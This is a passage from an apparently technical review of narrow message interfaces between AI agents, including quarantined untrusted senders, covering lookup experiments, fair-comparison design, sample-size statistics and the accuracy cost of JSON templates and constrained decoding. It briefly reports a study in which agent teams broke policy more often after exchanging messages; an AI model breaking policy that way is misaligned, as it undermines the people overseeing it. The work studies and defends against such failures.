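If the receiver can send the first message, it identifies the entry in log₂ K bits and the sender replies with one bit. For 1,024 entries, the total is 11 bits. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) use this problem to show how much harder one-way communication can be. If the sender is a quarantined model, only the 1-bit reply comes from the untrusted side, but the receiver's question reveals something about the user, as the shortlist in the previous section does.

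Chu and Shen tested this with 100 tables of 16 or 64 entries and a 64-token limit on the messages. The sender wrote entries as labelled rows, such as "E017=1". With one-way messages, a fixed rule sent the first seven rows, and both Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the receiver asked first, they answered all 100. In a control where the sender knew the question from the start, both methods scored 100. Asking therefore helped because the sender otherwise didn't know the question, not because it added a turn.

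Qwen senders that chose their own rows did worse than the fixed rule, with 66 correct for the 9B model and 69 for the 27B. They sent 2.8 and 4.9 rows on average, though seven would have fitted. This was partly due to the experiment's instructions, which were to plan for at most five.

Labels took up most of the 64 tokens. A labelled table of 64 entries takes 460 tokens, about seven for each bit of content. Chu and Shen then had a program write the table in hexadecimal, where one digit stands for four entries, and the same table and the question fitted into 33 tokens. The 27B model now answered every question about the smaller tables from a single message, and asking first no longer had an advantage. At 16.6 bits per token, 64 tokens can carry about 1,000 bits, so the interface had always been wide enough for these tables.

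| Entries in the table | Tokens for the whole table in hexadecimal, plus the question | Correct of 25, hexadecimal, 64-token limit | Correct of 25, hexadecimal, 256-token limit | Correct of 25, asking first, 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19–21 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 28–33 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 256 | 66–78 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 233–251 | 18 | 22 | 25 |

Agents that shorten their own notes face the lookup problem with ordinary text, because they know the current question but not the later ones. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this with gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model much newer than Chu and Shen's. They cut 300 paragraphs to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences the model judged necessary for one question. Compared with deleting sentences at random, this raised accuracy on that question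 by 11.4 points and made no detectable difference on the others. In one paragraph about Pushkin, the method kept the sentences on his early fame and dropped the one needed for a later question about 1820.

A more compact encoding also helped here. LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes individual words without seeing any question, tends to drop words like "the" and "of" and keep content words. At the same length, it beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points on the later questions. On recorded agent runs where later steps needed exact identifiers, the advantage disappeared and keeping whole sentences worked better.

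*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found a similar dependence when compressing the internal record a model keeps of a document it has read. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the popular method SnapKV beat the best of three trivial rules by 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could see the question, but lost by 0.066 when the question came afterwards. Published scores for such methods can therefore greatly overstate how well they would work in an interface whose sender has to write before it knows the question.

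### Complete messages and wrong answers

With a 256-token limit, the 27B model received the whole 1,024-entry table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. To find entry 700, for instance, it had to count to the 175th hexadecimal digit and unpack that digit into four bits. When Chu and Shen raised the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and reran the same prompts, the model answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are too few to estimate a failure rate, but missing information can't have caused them. Asking first also produced 25 correct answers and delivered only 28 tokens per case, but it used about eight times as much computation as the original hexadecimal run, measured in tokens processed.

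In larger groups of agents, free-text messages can carry plenty of content, and researchers disagree about whether failures come from poor selection or poor use. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave each agent some facts that every agent had and some that no other agent had. In one task, a town has to choose an evacuation route, and only one agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time.

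Li and colleagues then forced every agent to disclose everything at the start. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a subset of tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so its agents could use the facts but had failed to mention them. Accuracy rose to 80% under a much lighter rule, which required each agent, for two rounds, to state one or two relevant facts and a reason the favourite option might be wrong. So restricting what agents write can improve a system in which they choose poorly what to share.

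*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that agents collect enough information but can't combine it. On its easiest tasks, 88% of answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 were close to correct but only 62% were exactly correct. This evidence is weaker, because an agent that never received one number can also end up close to the right total. Distinguishing a missing number from an arithmetic mistake requires checking what each agent received.

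Chu and Shen did this check for the compatibility task. When the Qwen models took turns choosing which facts to send, they got 50 (9B) and 53 (27B) of the 60 cases right. Every error followed a message that left out a necessary fact, and the same models solved those cases when they had all the facts. The experiment's rules again contributed to the errors, since they advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although all three relevant ones would have fitted.

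Gemma failed even earlier in the lookup task. In 32 of 50 cases the question never reached the sender, usually because Gemma had sent an empty message. Asking first scored 35, against 37 for the fixed rule. In the 16 cases where both the question and the right entry reached the final reader, Gemma always answered correctly. The overall score therefore doesn't show that asking first is useless for Gemma, because the model failed to ask in most cases.

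Sending more text can also make results worse. GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of Shi and colleagues' mazes when it saw the whole map, but almost none when two agents each saw half and sent each other their full responses. Shi and colleagues suspect that long, noisy messages are hard to use. But a full response might not include the sender's half of the map, so poor selection could also explain the result.

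### Tracing a loss to its source

Under log loss, the three sources add up exactly. Let L be the receiver's actual loss, M the message it actually got, and F the lowest loss that any sender and receiver could achieve with the permitted form. With shared information counted as part of U,

L − H(Y | U) = [F − H(Y | U)] + [H(Y | M) − F] + [L − H(Y | M)].

The first bracket is the loss from information the form can't carry, the second is the loss from information the sender left out, and the third is the loss from information the receiver didn't use well. None of them can be negative. For most real tasks nobody can calculate these terms, but engineers can estimate them by replacing one part of the system at a time.

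| Source of the loss | Test that isolates it | Example from Chu and Shen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form | Have an ideal sender fill in the same form | Exact probabilities still gave only 44 of 60 | Different fields, a compact encoding, or letting the receiver ask first |
| Selection | Check which facts arrived, then supply the missing ones | The 27B model went from 53 to 60 of 60 | Required fields, better instructions, a fairer split of the length limit |
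| Use | Confirm that the message was complete, then change only the receiver | More reasoning raised 22 of 25 to 25 | More reasoning, a plainer encoding, a stronger receiver |

This comparison should also include the wide baseline, because a receiver that fails with all the evidence will also fail with a narrow interface. In the monitoring task, Gemma gave three invalid answers after receiving every sensor reading in messages and four when it had all the evidence directly, so widening the interface wouldn't have fixed these failures.

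Chu and Shen's tasks are much tidier than real work. Every probability is known in advance, and a program copied the chosen facts into the messages, so no sender could misstate them. Their models are also small by the standards of late 2026. No model can recover the connector types from two reports of 50%, but failures of selection and use depend on the model. In the lookup task, Qwen3.5-27B always forwarded the question, the 9B model occasionally omitted it, and Gemma omitted it most of the time, so stronger models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

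Nobody can list the facts sufficient to fix a real bug, but the same substitutions are possible. For Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, a skilled programmer could replace the original sender and fill in the fields using only the bug report. If the agent then fixed more bugs, the original sender had chosen the information badly. If it didn't, the team could give the same agent the full report, in a test without attacks, to find out whether the fields were too narrow or the agent couldn't use what it was given.

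## Designing a fair comparison

A team could measure how much of the loss in Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing test came from the narrow fields by including the planning model and the judge in both versions and changing only what the sender may tell the receiver. This works for any interface if the team has tasks with known right answers. The tasks should contain no attacks, because the wide version has no protection against them.

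### A procedure

Experimenters call each version under test an arm.

1. Write down everything that stays the same across arms: the models and their settings, the division of the task, the tools, and the limits on reasoning and output. Give all the prompts the same information. If the narrow form has a field for "file most likely at fault", tell the other arms that the faulty file matters.
2. Before the first run, decide how to score answers (including unreadable ones), which comparison is the main result, and how small a cost would have to be not to matter.
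3. Develop the prompts and fields on one set of tasks and keep a separate set for the test.
4. Run every arm on the same test tasks, and reuse the sender's saved messages wherever two arms need the same one.
5. Run the wide arm a second time. The two runs will disagree on some tasks, which shows how much scores move when nothing has changed.
6. Check the messages for the facts the task needs. Count the answers that hit the length limit, the answers the scorer couldn't read, and the tokens each arm used.
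7. Compare the arms task by task, and report the cost with its margin of error, overall and for each kind of task.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) pairs the repeat run in step 5 with changes known to have an effect, to confirm that the test can detect one. The message check in step 6 can come before running any receiver, as in *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026), which notes that a well-formed message can still omit a needed fact.

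| Arm | What the receiver gets besides its own information | What it shows when compared with the narrow arm |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The sender's message | – |
| Wide | The same message and everything the sender saw | The capability cost |
| No message | Nothing | Whether the message helps at all |
| Swapped | A message from another task, in the same format | Whether the content helps, or just having a message |
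| Stripped | The message without the facts the task needs | Whether those facts are what helps |

In the wide arm, the receiver gets the sender's message along with the full input. Otherwise only the narrow arm would benefit from the sender's reasoning.

The no-message arm needs as many attempts as the other arms. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions independently and then revise their answers. Before revising, each copy saw another copy's answer, another copy's full reasoning, or nothing new. On medical exam questions that the other copy had answered correctly, copies that saw nothing new corrected 7% of their wrong answers. Comparing revised answers with first attempts would wrongly attribute such corrections to the message.

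Swapped messages are useful because any extra text can change what a model does. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) measured how often agents in teams of four broke a policy on tasks they could have finished without communicating. Real messages raised violations by 20.3 points over withholding them, but by 16.4 points over placebo messages in the same format, so about 4 points came from receiving any message at all. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses swapped messages to test interfaces that pass a model's internal states.

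A changed answer is also weak evidence that a message was informative. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a different team led by Li and Yang calculated how much a system would gain if it always chose correctly between a receiver's answers with and without messages. They then replaced the messages with inputs that contained no information about the answer, such as messages written for other questions, matched for how often they changed answers. These inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the gain.

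If removing the supposedly needed facts makes no difference, the receiver may be getting them elsewhere, or the task may not require them. For example, a bug-fixing agent that can run the program may find the faulty file on its own.

### What else can change the score

Splitting a task can lower performance even when the interface is wide. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a chain of agents that worked through the same questions in steps. With a total limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 42% and the chain 38% across four models and two sets of questions. A team that used a single model as its baseline would attribute all of such a gap to its interface. The wide baseline avoids this by keeping the split. One arm of Yu, Zhou and colleagues' *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026)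 does so too, keeping the same subtasks but having them share one full record.

Two systems with the same reasoning-token limit may still use different numbers of tokens. On one of Tran and Kiela's question sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about twice as many reasoning tokens in the chain as it did alone under the same limit.

Longer prompts can also lower scores. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 got 88.7% of hard competition maths problems right with an 82-character prompt and 80.7% with a 1,280-character prompt that also let it answer in ordinary prose. A team that compares a page of field definitions with a one-line request is therefore testing prompt length as well as interface width.

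With a detailed JSON template, Haiku's score fell to 52.5%, largely because the token limit cut off its answers. A higher limit would separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of the template. If some answers still hit the limit, the team should report how many did so in each arm.

A scoring program can mark correct answers wrong. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a model's output, and the model's score on grade-school maths rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Such errors can bias a comparison of interfaces if the answers in each arm are formatted differently. A program can easily extract "parser.py" from a field but may miss it in a paragraph from the wide-interface arm, which would make the narrow interface look better than it is. Reading a sample of rejected answers from each arm would reveal this problem.

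Easy tasks can hide a loss of capability because they are well below the limit of what the model can do. Haiku got 96% of the grade-school problems right with or without the JSON template that badly hurt its performance on competition maths. A pilot run can show whether the wide arm already solves nearly everything. If it does, the team needs harder tasks.

A designer can also fit the interface to the test without meaning to. Suppose the narrow arm fails on three bugs that involve time zones, and the designer adds a time-zone field. The arm's score on those bugs no longer indicates how it will do on new ones. In their work on skipping messages, Li and colleagues held back some questions until they had finalized every rule. On those questions, their system skipped 39.9% of one agent's messages and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points that the messages had added.

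### Units of cost

Percentage points suit tasks that either succeed or fail. If the wide arm solves 60% of tasks and the narrow arm 55%, the capability cost is 5 points.

To judge whether 5 points is a lot, we need to know how much the message could have added. The share of the gap that the narrow interface recovers is

(narrow − no message) / (wide − no message).

If the no-message, narrow and wide arms solve 40%, 55% and 60% of tasks, the narrow interface recovers 15 of a possible 20 points, or 75%. This share is useful for comparing interfaces across tasks where messages matter to different degrees, but it becomes unreliable when messages hardly matter. If the three scores are 58%, 59% and 60%, the share is 50%, but a one-point change in the narrow arm's score would move it to 0% or 100%.

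Log loss suits a receiver that gives probabilities, and it can be compared directly with the information loss. However, a few failures can dominate it. Chu and Shen decided in advance to assign an invalid answer a loss of 13.8 nats, the same as for giving the right answer a probability of one in a million. One invalid answer in 100 then adds 0.14 nats to the average loss, while a receiver with no information that gives 50% to every yes/no question has an average loss of only 0.69 nats. It helps to report the number of invalid answers separately.

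Money or tokens spent per solved task is a good measure for systems that can recognize a failure and try again. If each attempt cost 10 cents, Jacob and colleagues' ordinary agent would spend about 15 cents per fixed bug and their protected agent about 22 cents. This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is too optimistic if there are some bugs the agent can't fix.

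It is better to report scores at several token limits, because extra computation may regain only some of the performance lost to a narrow interface. Tran and Kiela's chain of agents needed a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens to match the 39% that a single agent averaged with 500. But it never reached the 42% that the single agent averaged with 1,000, even when its own limit was 10,000. Reporting only that the chain needs "four times the computation" would leave out this second result.

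### How many tasks

If the tasks are independent and the true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and 3.7 with 180. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 60% on 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 81%.

Detecting a small cost takes far more tasks. If each arm runs on its own tasks, the number needed per arm is

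n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and δ is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 60% to 57%, n is about 4,200.

Running both arms on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference, because a task that is hard for one arm is usually hard for the other. Let b be the number of tasks that only the wide arm solves, c the number that only the narrow arm solves, and n the total number of tasks. The capability cost is (b − c)/n, since tasks that both arms solve or both fail cancel out. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It calculates (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

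In Tran and Kiela's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing the answers by question narrows the confidence interval. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the chain got wrong, and the reverse was true for 72. The difference is 52 questions, or 4.4 points, with a paired 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval to between 0.7 and 8.2. McNemar's test gives 52²/196 = 13.8, and chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 5,000 tries.

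When few tasks change, an exact version of the test is safer. It can't reach significance at the 5% level unless at least six tasks change, all in the same direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided exact test to check whether a modified model has got worse, and the same test suits checking the effect of a narrower interface.

For a paired test, the formula becomes n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²)/δ², where d is the share of tasks on which exactly one arm succeeds. A pilot run can estimate d.

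| Share of tasks on which exactly one arm succeeds | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point cost | Tasks needed to show that the cost is below 3 points, if it is really zero |
|---|---|---|
| Arms run on different tasks | 4,200 per arm | 3,300 per arm |
| 20% | 1,740 | 1,370 |
| 10% | 860 | 690 |
| 5% | 430 | 340 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that pairing cut the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. Those comparisons were between different models, and two arms that use the same model may well agree more often. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut for adapting the output of common sample-size calculators to paired data. In one example, the shortcut gives 515 tasks when the right number is 1,028.

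These formulas treat each task as an independent draw. Ten questions about one email thread give less information than ten questions about ten threads, because a thread that confuses the model on one question may confuse it on all ten. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Running each task several times also helps when a model's answers vary from run to run. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against making the model less random just to steady the scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

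Extra arms also create more chances for a false alarm. Four arms make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level gives up to a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a chance of about 19% in a simulation. The procedure therefore has one main comparison, named in advance. A team that tests several widths can use a stricter threshold for each test.

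### Showing that a cost is small

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few tasks to detect one. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling assistant did about as well with the narrow interface as without it, but the test had only 100 threads. A 95% interval that treats the arms as independent runs from a 7-point loss to a 9-point gain. The result is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a loss of 5 points.

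To show that a narrow interface loses little capability, a team first has to decide how large a loss counts as small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring this margin before the experiment, then checking the 95% interval for the difference. If the interval excludes every loss larger than the margin, the narrow interface is no worse than the wide one by that standard. Calling the two equivalent also requires ruling out gains larger than the margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none used a margin declared in advance.

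The last column of the table assumes that the true capability cost is zero. If it is 1 point, it is only 2 points below a 3-point margin, and with 10% disagreement the test needs about 1,540 tasks instead of 690. Singh uses the same formula to plan tests of equivalence in both directions, but the number of tasks it gives is too small for them. Those tests would have a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%, and reaching 80% takes 39% more tasks.

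A difference can also be statistically significant but still small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, detected a gap between the languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the declared margin of 10.

### Losses that averages hide

The overall loss is an average over the kinds of task in the test, so it can hide a severe loss on one kind when most of the others are barely affected. Across Fan's five benchmarks, the JSON template lowered Haiku's score by an average of 7 points. Haiku lost 34 points on competition maths, while its results on the other four ranged from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain. A team that uses the model for hard maths would greatly underestimate the loss if it relied on the average.

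Gains and losses can also cancel within one benchmark. In the medical exam experiment, Li and colleagues compared sending only an answer with sending the full reasoning. When the sender was right and the receiver wrong, the longer message raised the share of answers the receiver corrected from 39% to 80%. When the sender was wrong and the receiver right, it lowered the share of right answers the receiver kept from 80% to 42%. Average accuracy over the two groups rose by less than 2 points. A designer who looked only at that average would miss that the longer message made the receiver much more likely to follow the sender, whether the sender was right or wrong.

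Breaking the results down by kind of task requires enough tasks of each kind. If one kind makes up a tenth of 180 tasks, a 30-point loss on its 18 tasks means only five or six more failures. The exact test could barely detect that loss, even if no other task changed. The team can include more of the rare tasks than it would meet in practice, report the loss on them separately, and weight each kind by its real frequency in the overall figure.

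## What fixed output formats cost

The format cost is the performance a model loses by having to write in a required format, even when the format has room for all the content. Most research on it concerns JSON, a way of writing data as labelled fields, such as {"slot": "Friday 15:00", "confirmed": true}. A schema lists the fields a message must have and what each may contain.

### Instructions and masks

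The simplest way to get JSON from a model is to ask for it, usually with the schema and an example or two in the prompt. The model may still forget a bracket or add a friendly sentence, and then the program that reads the message fails. Masking prevents this. Before the model chooses each token, the software running it sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and scales up the rest:

p_mask(x | text so far) = p(x | text so far) · v(x) / Σ_w p(w | text so far) · v(w).

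Here p is the model's own probability for the next token, and the sum runs over every token w in its vocabulary. The value v(x) is 1 if at least one valid message begins with the text so far followed by x, and 0 otherwise. Engineers also call this method constrained decoding.

Masking checks only the next token, which changes what the model tends to write. Suppose a field accepts only "No reply" or a weekday, and the model is about to write "No, but Thursday works". The mask allows "No" because it is a valid start, but then the only valid continuation is "reply", so the model sends "No reply" instead of reporting that Thursday works.

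Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, using a rule that accepts the string 00000 and any five binary digits starting with 1. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. It produced one about 90% of the time without a mask and 30% of the time with the mask. Mixtral started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to finish 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the distortion for a model that assigns every string equal probability. The rule accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should come up one time in 17, but with masking it comes up half the time.

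To keep the model's own preferences among the valid messages, the software would have to choose each token with a probability proportional to

p(x | text so far) · c(text so far, x),

where c is the chance that the model, continuing freely, would end up with a valid message. Masking treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical. Park and colleagues' algorithm estimates it by sampling repeatedly and lowering the weight of beginnings that turned out to lead mostly to invalid text. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for the quality of its complete outputs.

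### The dispute over JSON

Park and colleagues blamed the mask. The same year, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that several kinds of format restriction made models reason worse, and that stricter ones generally did more harm. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B.

One of the study's worst results came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on a task that required joining the last letters of several names. The model was using JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON, and it did badly because it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response. Models write from left to right, so it had to answer before it had done any reasoning.

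Adding a schema to the request for JSON also lowered scores on grade-school maths, from 75% to 49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 87% to 23% for Claude 3 Haiku. But 60% of Claude's JSON answers had parsing errors, so much of its drop may come from broken formatting rather than worse reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had almost no such errors. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses in JSON mode than in free text.

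The reply, *Say What You Mean*, came from .txt, a company with a commercial interest in the question because it develops Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding. In it, Kurt pointed out that one JSON prompt told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on that model with clearer prompts. Accuracy with and without masking was 78% and 77% on grade-school maths, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The gain on last letters is about six of 150 questions, which could be chance.

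These experiments measured different things. Tam and colleagues changed the instructions along with the format, while Kurt's comparison on the last-letters task used the same JSON prompt with and without masking. Kurt's result suggests that masking did no harm on that task, but it doesn't test whether asking for JSON had already lowered the score. Kurt's free-text prompt scored lower than the JSON prompt, at about 65%, but it was also worded differently.

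### The instruction matters more than the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects. They tested ten models in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They ran the models in each format with the instruction alone, then with a mask as well. Three of the tasks had right answers: competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The fourth was open-ended writing.

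| Model | Accuracy in free text (%) | Change with the instruction alone (points) | Change with instruction and mask (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
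| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The figures are averages over the three tasks with right answers and, except where marked, all four formats. The first six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On average, the instruction lowered their scores by about 4 points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format separately. They found a statistically significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those the instruction alone was enough to produce a significant effect. Better decoding algorithms could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

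Despite that average, the mask matters a great deal in some cases. On competition maths in JSON, it increased the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B. GPT-5.4-nano did fine with masked JSON but lost 59 points on maths with masked XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered masked JSON but not other masked formats.

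Masking also raised the open models' rate of valid output from 56% to 92%. The accuracy figures don't reflect this benefit because the scoring gave credit for right answers even in a broken format. If a program receives the output, a broken message may be as useless as a wrong one, and masking would then improve the system overall despite the 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

The formatting instruction did not lower the average scores of three newer closed models, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. On the logic puzzles, formatting raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 7 to 14 points. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that it solved only in a structured format and found that most of its free-text failures were real reasoning errors. The template seems to have made the model work through the clues more carefully.

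Lee and colleagues first measured an average loss of 10.1 points on maths, but their scoring program missed right answers inside formatted text. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the loss was 6.6 points.

### Room to reason

Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the open models' formatted answers were shorter than their free-text answers to the same questions, and that right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. This suggests that the models left out reasoning to fit the template, but it doesn't prove it, because hard questions may affect both the length of an answer and its accuracy.

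Fan tested this more directly by varying the template on 100 hard competition problems. When the template had only an answer field, GPT-4o got 17% right, compared with 56% in free text. Adding a reasoning field raised the template score to 59%. Both templates had room for the answer, which was a single number, so the loss can't have come from a lack of width.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some problems this loss is unavoidable. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a schema allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after a single round of that computation. The paper shows that it can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which simple circuits of fixed depth can handle. Most computer scientists believe that this class excludes some ordinary problems, such as whether a network of one-way streets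 has a route from one place to another. If the same kind of model can write out intermediate steps before giving its one-bit answer, it can follow any step-by-step procedure, as long as it can write enough steps.

The theorem is about networks of any size, so it doesn't predict how large a network has to be before a given model fails. It also doesn't apply to a model that generates hidden reasoning before the restricted answer begins, as many current models do.

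Developers can accidentally leave a model no room to reason by forcing it to respond with a function call, in which it fills in arguments for a program to run. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its maths answers this way, it sent only the arguments, without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When it could reason in one turn and make the call in the next, it scored 59%.

A fixed format can lower a model's score even when the model has room to reason. Fan's most detailed JSON template had fields for restating the problem, listing the known values, describing each step and checking the result in two ways. To separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions, Fan also wrote a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with a one-line prompt, 53.7% with the long prose prompt and 34.3% with the template. Of the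 28-point drop, 8.6 points came with the longer instructions and 19.4 with the format. None of the model's answers with the template hit the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only to 36%.

Fan argues that JSON causes errors because keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks competes with reasoning inside the model. The evidence is consistent with this mechanism but doesn't establish it. A template can also make the model work in a poor order, or encourage it to stop once every field is filled. Fan sorted the answers that JSON had made wrong, and GPT-4o-mini's errors were spread among skipped reasoning, wrong approaches and arithmetic mistakes.

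### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that a fixed output format did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's performance, but in Fan's test the same model scored 36 points lower with one. Both tests used competition maths, though Fan's used only problems from the hardest level. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the template and the token limit.

| Test | JSON template | Token limit | Answers cut off | Change from free text (points) |
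|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | – | +1.1 |
| Fan | Detailed, with nested fields | 2,048 | 49% | −36.2 |
| Fan | Detailed, with nested fields | 4,096 | 9% | −7.0 |
| Fan | Detailed, with nested fields | 8,192 | 2% | −4.7 |

Of the 49 answers cut off at the lowest limit, 45 were wrong. Raising the limit to the level Lee and colleagues used removed most of the loss, and simplifying the template did too. In Fan's tests, Haiku scored 90.3% with only a reasoning field and an answer field, compared with 86.0% in free text.

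The 4.7-point loss that remained at the highest limit may not be due to the format either. The long instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points even when it answered in prose, so they could account for it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well as Haiku in free text and scored almost as well with the detailed template. On the problems that both models solved in free text, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, so Sonnet had far more of its token limit left for filling in fields. But when Fan later retested Sonnet with the detailed template, it scored 60% and then 63%, down from 93%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's system and kept the original figure. If the later scores are more representative, the detailed template lowers Sonnet's score too.

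### When no cost appears

The strongest evidence that fixed output formats do not generally reduce capability comes from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They ran GPT-4o on eight sets of questions in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, with several versions of the instructions. All the templates asked for reasoning and an answer. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

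The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at both the 5% and 10% significance levels. At the 5% level, two comparisons showed an effect, one a loss and one a gain, and chance alone would produce about one. At the 10% level, three showed an effect, and chance would produce two or three. The results are therefore consistent with no effect in any of the comparisons.

These results are also consistent with sizeable effects on hard tasks. GPT-4o got at least 94% right in free text on three of the eight sets, which left little room for a loss to show. On questions about running computer systems, its accuracy rose from 25% in free text to 33% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the test could have missed a loss of the same size.

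In Fan's study too, the large losses appeared only on harder problems. Fan therefore doubted that the newest closed models are immune and tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. It got 96.2% right in free text and 91.0% in JSON. Opus solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about 9% of the time. With extended thinking, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points.

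Opus 4.7 also lost 4 points on graduate-level science questions, a drop again too small to rule out chance. Combined, the two results are significant at the 5% level, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data. The results make it plausible that fixed formats slightly lower strong models' accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability, but none of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026.

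The effect of masking also seems to depend on how a model was trained. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that masking often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, but often hurt models trained to follow instructions when they had to generate longer answers. Even tasks that need little reasoning can be sensitive to format. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) compared formats that hold the same information for extracting facts from text. Changing the format sometimes shifted the F1 score by over 40%. This score combines the share of the facts a model finds with the share of its findings that are right.

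### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

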